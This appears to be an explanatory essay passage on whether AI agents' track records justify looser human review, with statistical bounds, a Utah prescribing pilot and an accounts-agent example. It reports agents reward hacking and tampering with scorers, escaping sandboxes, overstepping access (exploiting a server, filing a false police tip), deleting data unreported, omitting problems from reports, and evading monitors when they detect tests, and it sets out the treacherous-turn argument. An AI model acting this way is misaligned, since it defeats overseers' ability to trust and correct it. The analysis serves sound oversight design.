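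The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. The pilot's 12-month term ran until October 2026. The state must decide whether to extend it, and the state's FAQ doesn't record a decision.

In October, Utah approved three more health pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The partners include University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*).

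### What a clean record can establish

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no errors. The system's true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that is occasionally wrong can make no errors in 250 renewals by chance. An upper confidence bound describes how high the true rate could plausibly be.

If the cases are independent and the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. At any higher error rate, *n* cases without an error would occur less than 5% of the time.

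To find the bound, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms. This gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system makes no errors in n cases, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate at about 3/n. After 250 clean cases the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%. Halving the bound takes twice as many clean cases.

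Legion's record doesn't have to be clean. More than 98% agreement over 250 requests allows up to 4 disagreements, and more than 99% over 1,000 allows up to 9. The bound is then the rate at which a result that good or better would happen 5% of the time:

| Disagreements | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 250 | 0% | 1.2% |
| 4 in 250 | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 0 in 1,000 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 9 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.6% |

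Legion could therefore pass the 98% test with a record consistent with a true agreement rate of 96.4%. To be 95% confident that true agreement was above 98%, a regulator would need about 150 cases with no disagreements, or about 455 cases with four disagreements.

### How often luck decides

Another way to judge a threshold is to ask how often systems of different quality would pass it. These figures assume that each system's true agreement rate stays the same throughout and that its cases are independent:

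| True agreement rate | Passes the first test (250 cases) | Passes the second test (1,000 cases) | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Less than 0.001% | Less than 0.001% |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

The first test is weak by itself. About one in eight systems with 97% agreement would pass it, as would nearly half of those with 98%, a rate slightly below the standard. The second test catches almost all of these systems, but only after their prescriptions have gone out. A 97% system that passed the first test by luck would issue about 30 renewals in the next 1,000 that a physician would have questioned. This may be acceptable if the physician reads each case within hours and can call the patient, but it would be a poor design for payments to strangers.

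The tests can also reject good systems. A system with 99% agreement would fail at least one test more often than not. Lowering the thresholds would help it pass, but would also let more weak systems through. Only more cases would reduce both kinds of mistake.

Repeated attempts weaken any test. If a company with a 97% system could start a new count of 250 each time it failed, it would have about an even chance of passing the first test within five attempts. The state's FAQ says a missed benchmark "stops the advance", but it doesn't say whether the company may try again. A regulator that allows retries should require more cases each time or count the failed attempts in the record.

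The same problem affects the worked example for the accounts agent, where two good months in a row lead to promotion. Given enough time, an agent will eventually have two lucky months in a row. But the danger is small in this example, because even four errors in 400 payments put the upper bound on the error rate at 2.3%, well under the 3.6% limit for $50 payments.

### When 250 cases count for less

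The formulas assume that cases are independent and that the system and its work stay the same. Doctronic's pilot departs from these assumptions in several ways.

The original contract counted patients, but the revised rule counts prescriptions, and one patient can account for several. Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately for a second prescription and sometimes a third. If the system handles a patient's kidney disease incorrectly, it may get all of that patient's renewals wrong. In the extreme case, 250 clean prescriptions from 100 patients would provide only as much evidence as 100 cases, and the upper bound would be 3% instead of 1.2%.

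Pooling all renewals can also hide differences between drugs. Under the original terms, 250 patients could have included only ten who take a blood thinner. Ten clean renewals leave an upper bound of about 26% on the error rate for that drug, however well the system does with other drugs. This is the best argument for the change to separate groups, although a rarely requested group might take years to reach 250 patients.

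The system itself may change. Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing how often it had been too cautious. Physicians called about 31% of the escalations overcautious, which is nearly 9% of all cases. If the company tuned the system to approve these, the system would have no record of approving cases of that kind. The old results would still be useful for the straightforward renewals, but the newly approved cases should be counted separately, starting from zero.

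Cases that test a safety rule also need to be counted separately. Utah's newer pilots, which let an AI system diagnose a few minor conditions and recommend treatment, must reach at least 95% agreement and miss no "hard stops" over hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must end the automated process. If only 15 of 300 cases involve a hard stop and the system catches all 15, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 18%, because the other 285 cases don't test the rule. If a company instead tested the system on 300 invented patients who each had a hard stop, and it caught them all, the bound would be 1%, at least for patients like the invented ones.

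All these calculations also treat the reviewer's verdict as correct, so they take no account of errors that reviewers miss.

### A running score

A fixed test gives its result only at the end, but a gate that tightens or relaxes with an agent's record needs a score that updates after every action. A standard way to keep this score is the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the results so far.

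Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set the shape of the curve. Both start at 1, which makes every success rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible. Each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 1 to *b*. The average of the curve, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is the best single estimate of the chance that the next action will succeed.

After 246 agreements and 4 disagreements, *a* is 247 and *b* is 5, so the average is 98.0%. An agent with 48 successes and no failures would have *a* = 49 and *b* = 1, which also gives an average of 98.0%, but its curve is much wider. There is a 5% chance that this second agent's error rate is above 5.9%, and a 5% chance that the first agent's is above 3.6%. A scheme that promotes agents on the average alone would treat these two records as equal.

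The choice between the average and the cautious bound depends on how quickly the company would catch and reverse a mistaken promotion. With a clean record, the average error rate falls below the 0.36% limit for $500 payments after about 280 payments, but the 95% bound takes about 830. The average may be good enough if the company would reverse a bad promotion within days, but the company should wait for the bound if errors take months to surface.

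The starting values allow earlier evidence to count, which is useful but easy to abuse. Before the pilot, a study whose authors included Doctronic's founders compared the system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them, or 496 out of 500. Suppose physicians in Utah then reviewed 100 recommended renewals and agreed with 91:

| How the earlier study counts | Estimated agreement rate |
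|---|---|
| Not at all | 90.2% |
| At one-tenth weight | 93.2% |
| In full | 97.7% |

Giving the earlier study full weight hides most of the disappointing results. Its consultations involved a different task, so they should count for little in a decision about renewals. Someone independent of the company should set the weight before the results arrive.

An operator with a running score may also be tempted to check it after every action and promote the agent as soon as it reaches the threshold, which gives the agent hundreds of chances to pass by luck instead of one. The operator can avoid this problem by choosing a few checkpoints in advance, such as after 250, 500 and 1,000 actions, and setting a stricter standard to account for the extra checks.

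### How long the accounts agent would need

The rule of three turns the earlier cost figures into waiting times. The table assumes that nobody can recover a wrong payment, that the agent makes no errors during the count, and that it makes 200 payments of each size a month:

| Payment | A notice is cheaper if the error rate is below | Clean payments needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 3.6% | About 83 | Less than two weeks |
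| $500 | 0.36% | About 830 | Just over four months |
| $5,000 | 0.036% | About 8,300 | About three and a half years |

When an error costs ten times as much, the record has to be ten times as long. Large payments are usually rarer than small ones, so the wait would be even longer in practice. If the company replaced the agent's model once a year and restarted the count each time, the agent would never qualify to make $5,000 payments with only a notice.

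The agent that got 12 of 2,000 payments wrong has an observed error rate of 0.6%, with an upper bound of just under 1%. That is easily good enough for $50 payments but not for $500 payments, where even the observed rate is above the limit. More evidence probably wouldn't help unless the agent improved first.

### How much to check afterwards

After a promotion, the record grows only as fast as people review the agent's work. Doctronic's contract sets the review rate at 5% to 10% of renewals a month, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of cases reviewed. At 10,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample is 500 cases, enough to notice a modest rise in errors. At 100 renewals a month, the same rate yields only five cases, and finding no errors in five cases is consistent with an error rate as high as 45%.

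Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month, physicians review 50, and a software update raises the error rate from 0.5% to 2%. The month's sample then has a 36% chance of containing no errors, even though about 20 patients received a mistaken renewal. When volumes are low, a minimum number of reviews would protect patients better than a percentage. Reviewing more cases straight after an update would also help.

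In this respect the newer Utah pilots have better terms. Physicians must review a sample of at least 10% of cases, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement. A severe adverse event immediately returns the system to full physician review, so the state doesn't have to wait for enough cases to prove that something has changed.

### Why a record can't rule out rare disasters

Suppose one renewal in 10,000 would seriously injure a patient. A company that completed both of Utah's review stages would have handled 1,250 cases, with an 88% chance that none of them caused such an injury. To bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000, the system would need about 30,000 cases without a serious injury.

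The same arithmetic applies to an agent that could empty a company's bank account. Ruling out a disaster rate of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 payments without a disaster, or 125 years at 200 a month. A record of 1,250 payments without one leaves an upper bound of 0.24% on the rate. If a disaster would lose the company $1 million, the average loss could still be as high as $2,400 per payment, which is more than any saving in review time could justify.

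In the best-known version of this calculation, *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

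That version of the test needs the fewest miles because it allows no deaths. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove safety by test driving alone before putting cars on sale, and would need other methods too.

The estimate is now dated, and larger fleets can cover the distance sooner. AI agents can also build a record faster than cars, because a popular agent may take millions of actions a day across all its users. A developer that pooled the results could rule out much rarer failures than any single customer could. But the pooled record would describe the average customer. A firm with unusual suppliers or an old accounting system would still need its own evidence, because many of the worst failures depend on such local details.

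Less serious events are more common, so counting them partly solves the problem. By the same method, a fleet needs only about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches the human injury rate. A hundred cars could drive that far in about two months. For the accounts agent, a company could count attempts to exceed a spending limit or payments that a bank's fraud filter stopped. A run of near misses is a strong warning, but a lack of them is reassuring only if disasters would have the same causes. An agent that never tries to exceed its spending limit, for example, might still pay a forged invoice.

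## Can a good record mislead?

An agent can have an excellent record because it makes few errors or because its reviewers miss the errors it makes. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and gets 20 wrong. If reviewers catch 13.6% of the errors, as testers did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, they find about 3 of the 20. The record then shows about 99.7% success, although the agent was right 98% of the time.

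### Approval is not correctness

The 13.6% comes from a single coding experiment, so it may be far off for people who review payments or e-mails. Here is how the same agent would look with other reviewers:

| Share of errors caught | Where the figure comes from | Errors on the record | Success rate on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 1 | 99.9% |
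| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | About 3 | 99.7% |
| 50% | The assumption in the cost model | 10 | 99.0% |
| 60% | People in Yan's study who answered every request | 12 | 98.8% |
| 100% | A perfect reviewer | 20 | 98.0% |

An agent's record looks best when its reviewers are least attentive, because the errors they miss aren't recorded. The earlier limit for moving $500 payments to notify, an error rate of 0.36%, is based on a reviewer who catches half the errors. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the limit rises to about 1.3%, because the confirm gate is less useful. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time should stay at confirm under either limit, but this reviewer would record an error rate of only 0.27%. That is below both limits, so the agent could easily be moved to notify by mistake.

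An agent can also seem to improve because its reviewer is getting tired. If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, as it did over a session in Anthropic's experiment, this agent's recorded error rate falls from 0.34% to 0.10%. Weber and Taneja's promotion formula requires a falling correction rate, so the reviewer's fatigue could help the agent qualify for promotion.

A company can correct for the errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers find 3 real errors and catch 15% of the planted ones, the agent probably made about 20 real errors. This estimate is very rough when there are few planted errors. If reviewers caught 3 of 20, the number of real errors could be between about 8 and 94. If they caught 27 of 200, the range narrows to about 16 to 33. Both ranges ignore the luck involved in finding 3 real errors. If the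 planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, the agent will still look better than it is.

Another option is a blind second review, in which a second person judges the same actions without seeing the first person's verdicts. The overlap between their findings shows roughly how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 10 errors, the second finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 4 of the first one's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 40%. If the second reviewer's 8 errors are 40% of the total, there were about 20. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so both missed about 6.

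This calculation assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If a plausible explanation from the agent fools both of them, the true total is higher than the estimate. The second reviewer also has to see actions that the first one approved, which the second physicians in Utah's Doctronic pilot did not.

Checks on outcomes, such as the monthly reconciliation of accounts, can catch errors that both reviewers missed. But some outcomes take months to appear, and others never do. A patient who gets the wrong dose may stop taking the drug without telling anyone why.

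### When the agent can influence the check

An agent may also pass a check on outcomes without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks that offered realistic shortcuts. An agent could skip a verification step, work out the answer from information available alongside the task, or tamper with the functions that evaluated its work.

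In 72% of the cheating cases, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the shortcut. Thaman takes this as a sign that models often treat an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A reviewer who reads only the result would see a finished task and could miss the shortcut.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the same difficulty with its own tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations and warns that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has instead exploited the task or its environment. Specialists in testing have to check for this, so an accounts department that counts closed tickets should check for it too.

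*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that during a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. A company that asks several agents to check one another's work shouldn't assume their verdicts are independent.

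The practical answer is to use checks the agent can't tamper with. In Thaman's tests, simple changes to the environment cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed just as many tasks as before. For the accounts agent, this could mean comparing payments with the bank's statement, which the agent can't edit, instead of a spreadsheet it maintains.

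Logs also help, as long as someone reads them. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, which evaluates AI models, collected cases of agents misbehaving. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is encouraging, but a collection of known incidents can't include any that an agent successfully hid.

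### New tasks, higher stakes and new models

Even an accurate record describes only the work the agent has done. Suppose the accounts agent made 950 payments to familiar suppliers, with 0.2% of those payments wrong, and 50 to new suppliers, with 10% wrong. Its overall error rate is about 0.7%. If the company then expands and half of the agent's payments go to new suppliers, the error rate rises to 5.1%, although the agent hasn't changed.

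Higher stakes can change the work in a similar way. A fraudster has more reason to forge a $40,000 invoice than a $40 one, so the larger invoices an agent handles after a promotion may include more attempts to deceive it.

An agent may also behave differently when a task gets harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still solve the task honestly. If so, a clean record on easy work would be a particularly poor guide to how an agent will behave on the difficult work that owners most want to hand over.

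Good character may not carry over from one setting to another. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The remark is about training and is not a measurement of track records, but it gives some reason to doubt that an agent that behaves well in one job will do so in the next.

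Changing the model is the clearest reason to doubt an old record. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. In one scenario that Faisal describes, someone asked the agent to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it.

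| Company | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a record earned with one of them is weak evidence about another. The figures are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the gap between OpenAI's two models could easily be due to chance. The scenarios are also designed to tempt the agent, so the 4.1% rate for Opus 5.5 doesn't measure how often it cheats on everyday tasks. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

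A model can get better in one respect and worse in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model resisted hidden instructions about as well as Opus 5, or better. But when tested as an agent without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model tested. An owner who upgraded from Opus 5 because the new model cheated less might not expect that. Rankings also change with the test. Google's newest models did much worse than OpenAI's on cheating but were among the best at resisting hidden instructions.

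A company can respond to these problems by keeping each permission narrow and resetting the record when the model changes, as in the earlier worked example. But developers release models so often that a company that always moved to the newest version would hardly ever finish a count. Gray Swan's tracker gained reports on five models from Google and OpenAI between 10 and 18 November 2026 alone. The company could stay with one version for as long as the developer supports it, or run the new model in shadow mode while the old one does the work. It could also give the old record a small weight, as with the starting values of a running score. It shouldn't give the new model the old one's permissions just because both have the same product name.

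### Behaving well because someone is watching

So far, the agent's record has been misleading by accident. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more troubling possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name of the "treacherous turn". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system has goals that conflict with those of the people in charge of it.
2. It understands that people restrict or shut down systems that behave badly and give more freedom to those that behave well.
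3. While it is weak, open misbehaviour would fail and would cost it any later chance of achieving its goals. Behaving well is therefore the best plan for a system with bad goals, just as it is for one with good goals.
4. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, the reason for behaving well disappears.

If this is right, good behaviour under supervision doesn't show which of the two kinds a system is. Bostrom imagines decades in which smarter machines keep proving safer, so each success strengthens the case for trusting the next machine. That long record is real, but people couldn't use it to predict the change.

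An agent that gets 1% of its actions wrong has about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 actions without an error, so a clean record of that length all but rules out this kind of ordinary unreliability. But an agent that is biding its time would produce a clean record just as reliably as an honest one. If there is a 1% chance at the start that an agent is biding its time, the chance is still 1% after 1,000 clean actions, or a million.

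Bostrom also describes a version that needs no deception. A system whose goal is to please its sponsor might at first do so by being useful, because that is the only way it knows. Later it becomes capable enough to please the sponsor by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Its goal never changed, but its early behaviour misled people about what it would do with more power. On a smaller scale, an accounts agent whose goal is to keep the number of overdue invoices low could pay invoices promptly until it gains permission to edit due dates, then push the dates back instead.

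The main argument requires a system that has stable aims beyond the current task, understands how people supervise it, and hides those aims without slipping. One reply is that a system is unlikely to develop all of these at the same time. A system that could scheme but not yet conceal it would give itself away, and so warn people. The clumsy cheating in METR's collection is at least consistent with this. But the reply gets weaker as models get better at concealment, and it depends on people recognising the warning and acting on it.

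### What test recognition does and doesn't show

Bostrom's argument was hypothetical in 2014, but researchers can now study one part of it, whether a model can detect when people are testing it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes these findings in a review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

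A track record can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. According to the Indian broker and news site Upstox, Anthropic found a "moderate effect" on the behaviour of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, when it suspected scrutiny, and the model generally became more compliant.

None of this establishes that a model is planning anything. A model may have learned in training that certain situations call for extra care, much as a driver slows down near a speed camera without planning to commit a crime later. AISI also told the models to escape from a simulated sandbox in some of its tests, so their success at getting past a monitor is much stronger evidence of what they can do when instructed than of what they would do unprompted. But a lack of proof of bad intent isn't reassuring by itself, since a system that hid its intentions well would leave no proof either.

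Even the innocent explanation is a problem for the agent's owner. At a confirm gate, the agent may be able to tell that a person is checking, because its requests come back after a delay or with a refusal and a reason. The record therefore shows how the agent behaves when it can expect a check. Promoting the agent to notify removes that check, and so changes the condition under which it earned the promotion.

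An owner can test for this by letting some harmless, reversible actions through at random during the confirm stage, without a prior check, and reviewing them afterwards. If the error rate is higher among those actions, the agent's record at the gate overstates its reliability. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the error rate from 1% to 2%, the company would need about 2,300 actions in each group, or nearly two years of the accounts agent's payments. Random audits after the promotion serve the same purpose and are easier to arrange. They work best if nothing the agent can read reveals which actions someone will audit.

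The agent's motive matters most in the worst case. If an agent is just more careful in situations that look like tests, its errors will rise somewhat after a promotion, and audits will probably reveal the change. But an agent waiting for an opportunity to misbehave will produce clean audited work until the one action that matters, and auditing samples of its work can't solve that problem. Limits on what the agent can access help because they work whatever it intends, and research into models' internal workings might eventually help too.

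### Errors that nobody notices for months

Human inattention needs no clever agent to cause long delays. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described things that Claude had done on real websites and servers that nobody had intended. They fall into four groups:

- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server.
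- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get round the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins it reported earlier in the year.

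One of the forms was a police tip line. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the cases came to light in a review of transcripts that began in July. Anthropic looked for severe incidents first and milder ones later. That order is sensible, but it means that small errors, which make up most of a track record, surface last. Rijo also points out that Anthropic investigated itself and published neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so nobody outside the company can work out an error rate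 from the report.

An earlier case took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, which included the fourth incident, from January. Staff found that incident in August, while gathering material to share with METR.

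Before August, the scan would have counted January as clean. An empty search result can mean that nothing happened or that the search missed the right files, and the two look identical. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first stage flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding known incidents is a useful test of the method, much like catching planted errors, but four are too few to measure how often it misses an incident.

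### What the delay means for notify gates

These incidents happened in tests and internal work rather than at notify gates, apparently without a person receiving a notice of each action. An immediate notice about the police form might have led someone to withdraw the tip the same day. But a notice protects people only if someone reads it, recognises the error and can still undo it. The months of delay show how badly people can fail to recognise an error, even at a company that studies this kind of failure professionally.

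The delay changes the cost calculation. Suppose the accounts agent's bank can try to recall a payment within five days, and 80% of recalls succeed. If people notice 30% of wrong payments in that time, they avoid only 24% of the loss. With the earlier figures for $500 payments, where the agent gets 1% wrong and a reviewer catches half of those, confirmation then avoids $1.30 more in losses per payment than a notice and costs only $0.90 more. At the 40% recovery assumed earlier, the notice was the better choice. Before choosing a notify gate, an owner should therefore measure how long errors take to surface and compare that with how long the action can be undone.

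Errors that surface late can also lead to a mistaken promotion. In the earlier example, the accounts agent could move to notify after two months with at most 2 errors in each. Suppose it gets 5% of its $50 payments wrong, which is above the 3.6% limit and amounts to about 20 wrong payments in two months. If the manager catches 13.6% of them and the rest take longer than two months to surface, the agent has about a 70% chance of meeting the standard.

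A company can reduce this risk by waiting before it counts an action as a success. If 90% of wrong payments surface within 60 days, it can score March's payments at the end of May and add an allowance for the 10% not yet found. Promotion takes two months longer, but the record is more accurate. The company shouldn't delay demotion, because it can count an error as soon as someone confirms it.

If the agent writes the notice, it may leave out problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The same Astra model has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. That is another reason to have the software send the notice.

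People outside the company may be the first to see a problem. In the October cases, the operator of one link-shortening service, da.gd, contacted Anthropic. An agent that fills in forms or sends messages should tell recipients whom to contact, so they can report an error without having to trace its source.

Anthropic responded with stricter gates. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour, which amounts to demoting one kind of action to block. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for unexpected internet access and for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Rijo, Anthropic says the new tooling blocked every case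 in the October report. People had already found those cases, so the result doesn't show how well the tooling would catch a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed yet.

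## Should some gates stay closed whatever the record?

Some people want certain agent actions to stay at block or confirm permanently, however good the agent's record.

The earlier cost model can't justify a permanent limit. Suppose the accounts agent proposes a $5,000 payment that nobody could recover. A careful review costs $20 more than a notice and catches half of the errors. If the agent gets 1% of these payments wrong, the review avoids an average loss of $25, which is more than the extra $20. If a long record shows that the error rate is only 0.1%, the review avoids $2.50, and a notice is the better choice under the model. Keeping the gate closed anyway requires a reason that doesn't depend on the agent's measured error rate.

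### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue for the broadest limit. They grade agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on the program's next step. At successively higher levels, the model determines which preset path the program follows, then which tools it uses and how, then which steps it takes and when it stops. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code.

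They call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. At the lower levels, developers decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, stop the agent from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own functions can do things no developer foresaw, and might override a guardrail.

Mitchell and colleagues reached their conclusion by asking how the benefits and risks for 14 values, such as safety, privacy and efficiency, change as agents become more autonomous. They found that risks to safety, security and privacy grow. Some benefits grow too, because a more autonomous agent can do more work with less guidance. But they see no clear benefit in the final step to full autonomy. The analysis draws on research, marketing, surveys and news reports, so it is a reasoned judgment, not a measurement of how often each kind of agent causes harm.

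They argue that people are more likely to misplace their trust in a system that is usually right, and so may be least prepared for its failures. This argument applies directly to track records. They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. Those people could check independent evidence, but someone approving a one-line command usually can't.

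Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could compensate for human error or help researchers understand human intelligence. Some also expect that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous by nature and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over a system like that.

Feng and colleagues think the risks of fully autonomous agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they suggest two exceptions. In one, the material is so complex that people would make the result worse by stepping in. An experiment by He and colleagues gives this some support, since people's edits to a perfect plan lowered the success rate. In the other, the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect the outside world.

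The definition of full autonomy also makes the proposed ban hard to apply. Coding agents already write and run code, so whether the ban covers them depends on what counts as a predefined constraint. An agent in a sandbox with a fixed network policy would seem to be allowed, while the same agent with its permission checks off might not be. Because the ban is aimed at unpredictable actions, it would also miss some predictable actions that are very harmful. For example, it would allow an agent to make million-dollar payments unsupervised if the agent used only a fixed payment tool.

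### A short list of closed gates

A list of restricted actions deals with harm more directly. Several of the schemes described earlier have one, including Larsen and Moghaddam's.

The best candidate for a gate that stays closed is a change to the agent's own permissions. A wrong payment costs the company one payment, but if the agent wrongly raises its own spending limit, every later payment becomes riskier. The same is true if it switches off its logs, adds a name to the list of approved suppliers, or creates another agent with wider access than its own. An accounts agent doesn't need any of these powers to pay invoices, so the company loses very little by blocking them.

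Rare disasters are another good reason for a permanent gate, because a record would have to be impractically long to rule them out. But a gate on every irreversible action would be too broad, because it would include every ordinary e-mail. Some irreversible actions, such as a self-driving car's decision to brake, can't wait for approval. Permanent gates should therefore cover actions that are hard to undo, could do serious harm and leave time for a proper review.

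If payments above $5,000 require approval, an agent could still settle a $20,000 invoice without approval by making five payments of $4,000. This could happen even if the agent doesn't intend to evade the rule, because a dishonest supplier who knows the limit could send five smaller invoices. A second limit on the total paid to each supplier in a month would close this gap.

Some decisions may also call for a person even if a machine makes fewer mistakes. Someone who loses a benefit or is turned down for a job may want the decision to come from a person who can explain it and answer for it. A good enough record should eventually justify letting a machine decide if only the quality of the results matters, but not if people are owed an accountable human decision-maker.

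A permanent confirm gate depends on an attentive reviewer, which is a good reason to keep the list of such gates short. The list can also change when the action changes. If the company's bank began to guarantee refunds of mistaken payments for 30 days, the company could reasonably raise its limit without new evidence about the agent.

### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own MAI models and opened a six-week consultation. According to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the 37-page draft is meant to keep people in meaningful control.

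Microsoft's draft AI code includes red lines that neither businesses building on its models nor their users can override. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists bans on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, on deception to evade oversight, and on resisting correction or shutdown. A model also may not widen its own goals, and any agent it delegates work to must follow limits at least as strict. Because a business can't override these rules, it couldn't relax them for an agent with a good record.

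The draft also ranks human control above finishing a task. Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that a model must fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. This rule addresses a problem seen in the cases Anthropic reported in October, where Claude had mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. However, users may think a model is broken when it has stopped for a good reason, so Hennis advises companies to warn their service desks.

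Several other provisions in Hennis's account resemble gates:

- Autonomous work has an agreed stopping point, and the model needs new authorisation to continue past it or restart. This is a confirm gate on the whole job.
- The model should have only the system access it needs.
- The model must tell people about operations with lasting effects before it runs them. Unless it also waits for an answer, this would be a notice given in advance and not a hard gate.
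- Text in files, web pages, tool results and messages from other AI systems carries no authority by default, so an instruction hidden in an invoice shouldn't count as an order.

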